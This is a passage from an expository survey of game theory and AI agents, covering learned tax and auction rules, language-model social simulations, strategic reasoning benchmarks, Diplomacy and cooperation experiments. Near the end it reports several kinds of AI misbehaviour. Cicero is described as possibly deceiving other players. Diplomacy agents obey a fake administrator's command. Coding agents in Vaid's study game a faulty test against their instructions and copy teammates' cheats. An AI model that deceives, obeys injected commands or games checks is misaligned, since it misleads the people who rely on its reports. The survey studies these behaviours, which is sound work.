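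In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) had a program search for the rule as well. In their simulated economy, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Each worker learns how to earn the most for its effort under the current taxes, while a planner learns a tax rate for each income bracket by observing the results. The planner's reward depends on equality and productivity, and the planner can observe incomes and resources but not the workers' skills or preferences.

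Training two levels together is difficult because every change in the tax changes what the workers should do, and the workers' adjustments change what the tax achieves. Zheng and colleagues made training more stable by introducing the difficulties in stages and rewarding some randomness in behaviour. The damped updates in the last section have a similar stabilising effect.

The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the best-known alternative, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. They had a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to people on low incomes. The learned schedule still did well even though the workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods.

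In a test with paid human participants, the learned schedule lost its 16% advantage and achieved about the same trade-off as Saez's formula, though it did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. This is a respectable result for a schedule that nobody had adjusted for people, but it suggests that much of the original gain depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

Two later studies based their simulated agents on data about real people. Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to share out the proceeds of an online investment game, using simulated players that imitated human ones. Real players then voted on the results, and most preferred the program's rule to the human-designed alternatives. Seth Karten and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, kept the tax problem but replaced both the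 workers and the planner with language models, and matched the workers' incomes and backgrounds to United States census data. The planner's taxes produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula in simulations of up to 100 workers. Koster's study is the stronger evidence because real players could reject a bad rule.

Auctions allow a simpler approach. In 2019 Paul Dütting and colleagues trained a neural network that takes bids and decides who wins and what they pay. Training raises the seller's revenue and penalises any gain a bidder could make by misstating how much it values an item. If honesty is the bidders' best strategy, the designer needn't simulate them learning to cheat. Zheng and colleagues note that this approach can reproduce known optimal auctions and handle cases with no known theoretical solution. Bidders may still have a small incentive to lie, because training may not remove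 it completely.

### Language models in place of people

In a traditional agent-based model, the researcher has to write every behavioural rule by hand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to choose the agents' actions instead. Each agent receives a description of a person and a record of what has happened to the agent so far, and the language model uses these to choose the agent's next action. The agents can haggle, gossip and respond to events that nobody wrote a rule for.

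Designers can limit how much of a simulation they leave to language models. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the models make only the strategic choices, such as where to invest or what to regulate, and fixed rules determine the market's response, so readers have less to take on trust. But *ABSClaw* (2026) points out that many systems now have language models write the simulation code too, which makes it hard to inspect who acts when and what each action changes.

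The agents often seem human, and many researchers have accepted that as evidence. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies used believability, judged by people or other language models, as their main test. But a simulation with believable agents can still get the group's behaviour wrong, because the results also depend on who meets whom, what they see, and how the simulation starts. Believable behaviour in a familiar setting is also weak evidence about the effects of an untried policy, which is usually what the simulation was built to study.

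A better test is to rerun an experiment whose human results are known. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) does this for two well-known studies of cooperation. The researchers began with the simplest possible agents and added components, such as reasoning about what others think, only when the agents failed to behave as people had. In one of these studies, groups contributed more to a common fund when members could gossip, and more still when they could also expel someone. The agents reproduced the effect of gossip, but reproduced the effect of expulsion only after the researchers added a component for strategic thinking. The researchers then used the agents to predict the results of new experiments.

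This procedure is sensible but has two weaknesses. Adding components until the agents match a known result can fit that result without capturing its cause, and the training text may already contain the original studies. The real test is therefore whether human experiments confirm the new predictions.

A simulation can also give the wrong forecast if it matches the average person but not how much people vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem: simulated people vary too little. In the bread market from the second section, suppose the average shopper will change shops to save 80 cents. If all 100 shoppers are average, a shop that cuts its price from $5 to $4 gets every customer and makes a profit of $200 instead of $150, so a price war is likely. If shoppers vary around the same average and only 70 buy from the cheaper shop, undercutting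 doesn't pay, and both shops can stay at $5.

Results can also depend on details that should make no difference. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent received the same description of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When the researchers wrote it as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. But changing how the agents saw the history of play usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

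All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may be steadier. But the gap between 77 and 1 shows that a check on one model can't establish that another is reliable, so researchers would have to repeat it whenever they switch. Ye and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity to bullet points, which reflects the software, from the useful kind. If a forecast changes with the number of loyal customers, for example, that number is worth measuring in the real market.

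Some critics would use these simulations only to generate hypotheses. Ye and colleagues would allow other uses, provided that stronger claims pass more demanding checks, from a few for an exploratory idea to the most demanding for policy advice. They accept that a result may be weaker than evidence from people even if it passes every check. A shopkeeper could reasonably use simulated customers to narrow twenty pricing plans to two, then test both on real customers.

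## How well do language models reason about opponents?

A language model that stands in for a shopper in a simulation should choose as people do, mistakes included, but one that plays on somebody's behalf has to do well against its opponent. That can take three different abilities. The first is *finding a good move from the rules*, as when the guard from the first section uses only the payoff table to work out that protecting A 80% of the time keeps the average loss to 0.8. The second is *predicting a particular opponent*. A guard who knows that today's attacker always goes for A can protect A and lose nothing. The third is *adapting over repeated play*, as when a guard who starts out knowing nothing about the attacker notices, after a week of attacks on A, that B is never the target. Most tests of language models measure only one of these abilities, and a model may be good at one and poor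 at another.

### Unnamed games and memorised answers

A model may score well on a famous game such as the prisoner's dilemma because it remembers the game from its training text. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that answers the textbook games perfectly, on unnamed games with random payoffs. With four attempts at each game, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success on two-by-two games to 10%.

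The researchers then trained the model on two-by-two and three-by-three tables with a solver's answers. Its success rate on five-by-five tables, which it had not seen in training, rose to 61%, or 33% counting only its first attempt. So it had learned something about calculating equilibria, but its success rate fell to about 7% on twelve-by-twelve tables, whereas a linear program solves all these games exactly.

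These tests measure whether a model can find a move from the rules, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about the best models. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested much stronger models on games that nobody had played before. Their software generates two-player zero-sum betting games similar to the small poker game described earlier. It varies the deck, the number of private cards, the order of betting and the scoring, and it adds rounds such as auctions and secret peeks. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, may look at an opponent's card with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and loses three points for every king held at the end. They picked 50 games from a pool of 2,000, choosing ones that differed from each other as much as possible. A model can't have memorised the solutions to these games, though it can still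 use what it knows about betting in general.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, which the two models replayed with their seats swapped so that neither benefited from the better seat.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | +0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | +0.63 |
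| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | +0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | +0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | −2.56 |

A strength of zero is the average of the twelve models. The difference between two models' strengths estimates how many chips apart they finish, so GPT-6 Astra should end a typical game about 3.3 chips ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. In the games they played against each other, it finished an average of 3.2 chips ahead. The order at the top is uncertain, partly because GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined late and faced fewer opponents.

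The models differed most on games in which the best move depends on what happens later in the deal. The gap between the top six models and the bottom three was 1.9 chips wider in the third of games with the most of this dependence than in the third with the least. The gap narrowed on games in which the best move depends on who the opponent is. The leading models' advantage therefore seems to come from planning ahead rather than from reading the other player.

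### Breaking even against perfect play

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, which is the best any player can do on average against an equilibrium when it plays both seats. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In the tournament games that the researchers could score move by move, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as the best available action. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close the models come to perfect play in those games.

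A model can break even and still be easy to beat. For example, an attacker who hits A every day also breaks even against the 80–20 guard, but gets nothing once the guard notices the pattern.

The models are too predictable at points where the equilibrium chooses between actions at random. When researchers gave each model the identical prompt ten times, no model mixed its answers as the equilibrium does. The strongest models nearly always gave the action the equilibrium chooses more often, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. If it played perfectly everywhere else, an opponent who knew its habits could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. The loss is small in these games, but a predictable attacker in the guard's game would lose everything. A user can avoid the problem by asking the model for probabilities and having ordinary software draw the action.

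### What a model gains from knowing its opponent

To separate prediction from calculation, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Other models played against these programs, with and without the program in the prompt. Seeing the program added 0.72 chips per game to their results. For five games, the researchers could also work out the best reply, so they scored the models from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could see the program and 0.81 when it couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. The scores above 1 are due to sampling error.

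A strong model can work out how to beat an opponent whose strategy it knows, but it often guesses an unknown strategy wrongly. One of the 50 games uses only three cards, and everybody knows who has the queen. As in the small poker game earlier, a bet from the other player means either a king or a bluff with a jack. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both correctly derived the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs nine times in 13. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which was a mistake because Llama called with the queen every time. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each of these bluffs and finished 0.95 chips below average on this game. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed.

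The models had little chance to learn about an opponent within a single deal, because they had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who the opponent was. This may be why written reasoning about the opponent wasn't linked to better results, while reasoning about hidden cards and later rounds was, in the games that called for it.

More thinking helped less clearly than knowing the opponent's program did. The researchers had four models play identical deals with high and low *thinking budgets*, which limit how much a model may reason before it answers. All four won more chips with the higher budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most (0.53 chips per game) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least (0.06). Chance could explain every gain except Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which rested on only three games.

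Behavioural economists measure prediction more directly by sorting players into *levels*. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the guard's game, A is the richer target, so a level-1 attacker hits it and a level-1 guard protects it. A level-2 attacker expects A to be guarded and hits B. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the levels of six models from their choices in 15 small games. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B were near level 1, and the other three were at about 0.7. All six models' levels rose, to between 1.0 and 1.5, when the prompt included the record of earlier rounds. Five of the six fell when each model could first consult another copy of itself as an adviser.

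These models are now old, and the measure has limits. A higher level is not always better, because the best reply to a level-1 opponent is level 2, not level 4. Some games also can't be used to distinguish between levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player at any level above 0 defects.

### Adapting over many rounds

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested adaptation by having six models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats the one it just played. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of this program, and people finished 2.0 ahead. The other program changes its move after a win and repeats it after a loss, so a player who has just beaten it can win again by repeating the same move. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program, but the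 models finished 6.4 wins behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did worst, finishing 20 wins behind.

A model that beats one predictable opponent and loses to another has probably not worked out either opponent's rule. Its usual play may just happen to work against the first. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and *GENSTRAT* doesn't test whether newer ones can learn an opponent's strategy over several deals. There is some reason to expect they can, because in the matches against 43 old rock-paper-scissors programs described in the last section, a language model that predicted the next throw did about as well as the best evolved strategies.

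### Which older findings still hold

In 2023 and 2024, researchers often found that language models failed at simple games. GameBench, a set of games from 2024, is typical. None of the models tested on it matched people, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play, as Duffy, Paech and colleagues note in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). Results like these no longer describe frontier models. The *GENSTRAT* tournament included an older model, Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024, which finished last, two chips per game behind the next-weakest model. Weaker models in the tournament lost mostly through basic errors that the frontier models seldom made, such as calling a bet with a poor hand.

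Models also used to lose track of the position in a game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games. The models were given the rules in a formal logical language, a position and the players' moves, and had to work out the next position. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every detail right in over 95% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 31%. Accuracy fell when the models had to follow several moves in a row. The test covered only rule-following, so the models didn't have to choose moves or reason about an opponent, but a player who misjudges the position can't do either well.

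Outside tools can make up for weak calculation. Minhua Lin and colleagues (2026) study models that use tools in professional-style poker tasks. When the tool is an equilibrium solver, a good result shows that the model can pose the problem to the solver and use the answer, but not that it could have found the move alone.

Besides their trouble with randomising, two weaknesses have lasted longer. The first is sensitivity to framing. In Ye and colleagues' 2026 experiment from the last section, changing the prompt's layout made some models cooperate far less. But when Shadarevian and colleagues clarified an ambiguous sentence in the rules of 12 betting games, the models' decisions stayed the same, apart from one model's bids in an auction. This may be because wording matters less when the payoffs determine the best move than when it depends on what the players expect of each other. The two studies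 used different models and changed different parts of the prompt, so this is only a guess.

The other weakness is that a model's skill varies from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues built six more games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Across all six, ten models ranked almost exactly as they had in the betting games, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation with a general chatbot ranking was only 0.72, so strategic skill does carry over between kinds of game. Rankings in individual games matched less closely. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Anyone choosing a model for a particular kind of decision should therefore test it on that kind.

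### Cicero

Players in card games communicate only through their bets, but in the board game Diplomacy they also negotiate in private. Seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901, and after negotiating each turn, they all reveal their orders at once. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's, but the rules don't enforce promises. In 2022, Meta built Cicero, the combination of planner and language model described in the second section, to play Diplomacy.

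Cicero chose its moves and wrote its messages in these steps:

1. A model trained on human games predicted what each player would probably do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner looked for moves that would earn each player more, with a penalty for straying from what people would play. This resembles the damped update described earlier, with human play as the reference strategy.
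3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned move and the move it expected from the recipient.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have harmed Cicero's position.

Cicero replanned as new messages arrived. The link to human play mattered because a program trained only with copies of itself can develop conventions that people don't share, as the Hanabi programs did. Across 40 games against people, Cicero scored more than double the human average, according to Meta AI.

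Researchers disagree about whether Cicero deceived its opponents. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero's messages matched its plans, so it generally did not lie. Peter Park and colleagues argue in a 2024 survey of AI deception that it did deceive them. In one of their examples, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then assured England that it would help defend those waters.

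A separate analysis put the players' messages into a structured form and compared the promises in them with the orders that followed. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages were often incoherent and didn't reflect its moves. The researchers concluded that it won more through strategy than through communication.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Cicero could promise support in line with its current plan, then change the plan and break the promise without intending to mislead anyone. If deception requires an intention to mislead, broken promises alone don't establish it, though the North Sea exchange is harder to excuse. Whatever the cause, Cicero's promises seem not to have predicted its moves very well, which is what matters to a player deciding whether to trust it.

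### Diplomacy with general language models

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a purpose-built planner. Duffy and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary language models can play full games of Diplomacy without either. Their software gives each model a description of the board in words, the nearest enemies and targets for each unit, and a list of legal orders. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Since the opponents were weak models and not people, these results don't show whether any of the models could match Cicero.

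Negotiation didn't always help the better player. Without it, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, but with it the lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations may have made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory.

The prompt also mattered a great deal. Devstral-Small won three games in ten with the basic prompt and nine in ten with one that urged it to attack. A ranking of models under a single prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits each model.

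In another experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked about as often as the most successful of these tactics, and shifted the other powers' loyalty more than twice as far. The target was always Mistral-Small, another small model, and stronger models may resist. But the result suggests that an agent may treat its opponent's messages as instructions, a risk that human negotiators don't face.

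Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* describes a public series of games between language models. Its makers write that the models lie, scheme and form shaky alliances, but a few showcase games can't establish how often a model behaves this way. The next section covers larger experiments on cooperation.

Researchers have also begun to train language models by having them play games. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two training runs in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, played 6,400 games of Diplomacy, costing about $30,000 in total. The model played in groups of 16 games with the same random seed for its opponents, and training made the choices from above-average games more likely. It earned one point for each supply centre (a territory that supports armies and fleets) it gained and 0.02 for each message it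 sent while players were choosing their moves. The model improved in only one of the two runs.

It also began to repeat rewarded kinds of behaviour in similar situations where they earned nothing. Yan and colleagues treat this as *reward hacking*, in which a program learns to satisfy the scoring rule instead of the purpose behind it. The scoring was also limited because games stopped after ten phases, which gave the model little reason to keep an ally for a longer game. When the researchers put some of the patterns they had found into the prompt of an untrained agent, its score rose by 14%.

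## Do AI agents cooperate with one another?

A model that can work out which move earns the most points may still choose another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction implies that both players should defect in every round. Some language models defect in almost every round, while others cooperate in most of them, and a model's skill at other games poorly predicts which it will do.

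### Cooperation rates in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Each model read the rules in words and the history of earlier rounds, then chose between options with neutral names such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not influence its choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated this length.

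Across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a shared fund, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once. The models differed less in coordination games, where they matched their partner's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds. Their scores for strategic depth, which measure how many steps ahead a player reasons, were also fairly close, at 0.54 to 0.90.

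Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. That holds best for Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. But rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's, so for those two companies the developer is a poor predictor of how a model will play.

### What happens in the last round

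The tenth round shows what a model does when nobody can punish a defection afterwards. The table gives percentages for six models, and its last two columns show how often each model cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated or defected.

| Model | All rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
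| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso sorts the models into three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating to the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 but in none in round 10. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, whatever its opponent did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of these patterns because its cooperation rate roughly halved in the last round.

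Opus 4.6 seems to have treated the last round like any other, so its 57% cooperation rate in that round doesn't mean that it betrayed the other 43% of its opponents without provocation. It played something close to tit for tat, and many of its opponents were programs that defect. If about six in ten of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, its usual responses would produce a rate of 57% in round 10.

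Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake and that the Gemini models build up trust in order to exploit it. The choices alone can't establish either motive. As Affonso acknowledges, a model that cooperates in round 10 may value fairness or may not have applied backward induction. The points in the prompt also count as payoffs only if the model is trying to collect them. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal and the story around the game, but did not run those tests at scale. The models' written reasons mention fairness or reputation where one would expect, but they can leave out what determined the choice.

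The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, five times in each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each. Partly as a result, after the first round, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 39.8% of the time overall. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus 4.6 and kept its own response rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. But Opus 4.6 partly created that mix by cooperating, since reciprocating opponents cooperate in return, so the design doesn't show how much of the gap reflects a real difference between the two models.

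### Changes from one version to the next

Cooperation rates fell with each generation of OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. They rose with each generation of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. The comparison is reasonably fair because all six models faced the same kinds of opponent.

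The larger models don't continue either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. The rates change substantially and unpredictably between versions, so they are a weak guide to the models that have replaced these.

GPT-5 Mini defected 94% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o Mini, and cooperated an eighth as often. A supplier used to the older model would notice if a firm switched to the newer one. But defection would be less than twice as frequent, not 33 times as frequent, as Affonso warns.

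### Tournaments in which successful players multiply

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether cooperating improves a player's score, which a cooperation rate alone doesn't show. It used evolutionary tournaments, which extend Axelrod's simulations. Most tournaments began with ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, and two language models, with two copies of each. Every player met every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game had a fixed probability of ending, which the models were told. The population then changed according to the scores, and the process ran for five phases.

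If a strategy has $N$ copies and averages $F$ points per move, and $\bar F$ is the average of $F$ over all the strategies still present, its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

$$N' = N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2.$$

The program rounds this to a whole number and then adds or removes copies to keep the population at 24. Squaring exaggerates differences in score, so two copies that score 20% above the average become $2 \times 1.44 = 2.88$, which rounds to three. But rounding hides small differences. Two copies that score 10% above the average become 2.42, which rounds to two.

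The table shows the four tournaments with the newer pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell for a model gives the number of its copies in the fifth phase and its cooperation rate.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 copies, 88% | 2 copies, 85% | Bayesian program, 7 |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 2 copies, 87% | 3 copies, 84% | Bayesian program and generous tit for tat, 4 each |
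| 25% | 2 copies, 87% | 2 copies, 77% | None (no change) |
| 75% | 0 copies, 96% | 16 copies, 2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16 |

The Bayesian program guesses which of four simple strategies its opponent is following and plays the best response. It did at least as well as either language model in the longer games. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the unchanged population at 25% as an ecological "sweet spot", but rounding may explain it just as well, since a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third copy.

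When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the next round is worth only a quarter as much as the present one, well below the half required to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time. It cooperated only once in a coded sample of its explanations, and in that case it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33.

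GPT-4o mini opened by cooperating, and most matches ended before it could do anything else. When its opponent defected, it scored 0 and the opponent scored 5. It retaliated in five matches, but each ended immediately afterwards, and it was gone by the third phase. Its average score of 2.17 points per move was close to Gemini's 2.21, but it played only while there were still cooperators to meet, whereas Gemini's average includes the later phases, when it mostly met copies of itself. The only other survivor by then was a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection, so in nearly every match each player scored 1 point per move. Defection won the tournament, but mutual cooperation would have given each player 3 points per move.

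In a separate tournament between three language models, the Bayesian program and a random player, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini grew from four copies to six and Claude 3 Haiku to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. Each tournament ran only once, so these small differences could easily change in another run. The elimination at 75% is too lopsided to be explained by such variation.

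### Why the two studies disagree

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless, but Affonso's figures for the newest small models suggest the opposite. Most of this conflict comes from differences in the model versions tested. GPT-4o mini was more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies. The order reversed only with later models, which Payne and Alloui-Cros did not test.

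GPT-4o mini cooperated 50% of the time in Affonso's games but at least 87% of the time in the tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time in Affonso's games but 85% of the time when matches had a 10% chance of ending. Differences between model versions don't explain these gaps, because the models were the same.

Opponents explain some of the difference, because Affonso's cheaper models often played against models that defected. But both models also responded differently to the same move in the two studies. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o mini cooperated 67% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 54% of the time. In the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, their overall cooperation rates were so high that both must have cooperated more than 80% of the time after an opponent cooperated. Both models rarely cooperated after a defection in either study.

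The remaining possible explanations are the games and the prompts. Affonso averaged results over ten different games, announced the last round and labelled the moves with neutral letters. Payne and Alloui-Cros used only the prisoner's dilemma, ended each match at random, named the moves C and D, and told the models to maximise their total score. Any of these differences could matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate went from 77% to 2% when only the chance of ending changed, and another model's rate moved by 76 points in Ye and colleagues' experiment with bulleted prompts. Nobody has varied these features one at a time for the two models that both studies tested. Older work makes the picture less clear, because *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a study in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, never cooperated again after its opponent defected once.

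A cooperation rate therefore describes how a model behaves in a particular game with a particular prompt, so these experiments can't support a general claim such as "OpenAI's models cooperate."

### When agents do better by differing

In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same model can do well if both cooperate. But making the same choice can hurt copies in the *minority game*, where an odd number of players each choose side A or side B at the same time. Players on the less crowded side gain 1 and the rest lose 1, so if the players are all copies and choose the same side, they all lose. Drivers choosing between two roads face a similar problem, because a good reason for taking the quieter road stops being good if every driver acts on it.

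Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked what a better model is worth in this game as more players use it. Suppose that the weaker agents lean slightly towards A, each choosing it with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, and that each stronger agent sees this and chooses B with probability $q$. On average a weaker agent adds $2\varepsilon$ to the crowd's pull towards A, and a stronger one adds $2q-1$ to the pull towards B. If $f$ is the share of stronger agents, the pulls balance at

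$$f^* = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

Below this share, B is usually the less crowded side and the stronger agents win. Above it, the stronger agents make B crowded. They would keep a small advantage if they could split between the sides, but they lose to the weaker agents if they all follow the same reasoning.

The experiment had 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They saw the winning sides of the last three rounds. These are the average payoffs per round:

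| Agents running the stronger model | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

The payoffs are negative because most players lose in each round. Eleven players tossing coins would average about −0.25, and the best possible average is −0.09. A group made up only of the stronger model therefore did worse than coin-tossers, while the weaker model did about as well as them. The stronger model's advantage had disappeared by the time two of the eleven agents used it, a share of about 0.18, which is close to the predicted $f^*$ of 0.14.

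This was a small pilot with two or three runs for each row, so the lone agent's advantage could be chance. The evidence for the loss at six agents is stronger, but the loss is less surprising than it looks, because any six players out of 11 who follow the same rule form the majority, whether or not they have read the crowd correctly. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number that it could use like a coin flip. This made the stronger agents act less alike in two of the three group sizes, but it didn't restore their advantage, and few of their choices followed the number. That fits the earlier evidence that language models randomise badly unless software does it for them.

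Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of the same weakness outside this game. When 30 copies of a model started building a computer game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents sharing a limited job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could exchange messages, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

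### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that work together can also copy one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

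Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label or the message around it:

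- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- A single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no teammate to copy. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did.

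Agents probably treat acceptance as permission, which is why the label matters so much. They probably also learn how to cheat from the record, which is why many copy a cheat that has been rejected. The last result complicates Vaid's claim that cheating emerges spontaneously in teams, because the team instructions contained that sentence about acceptance.

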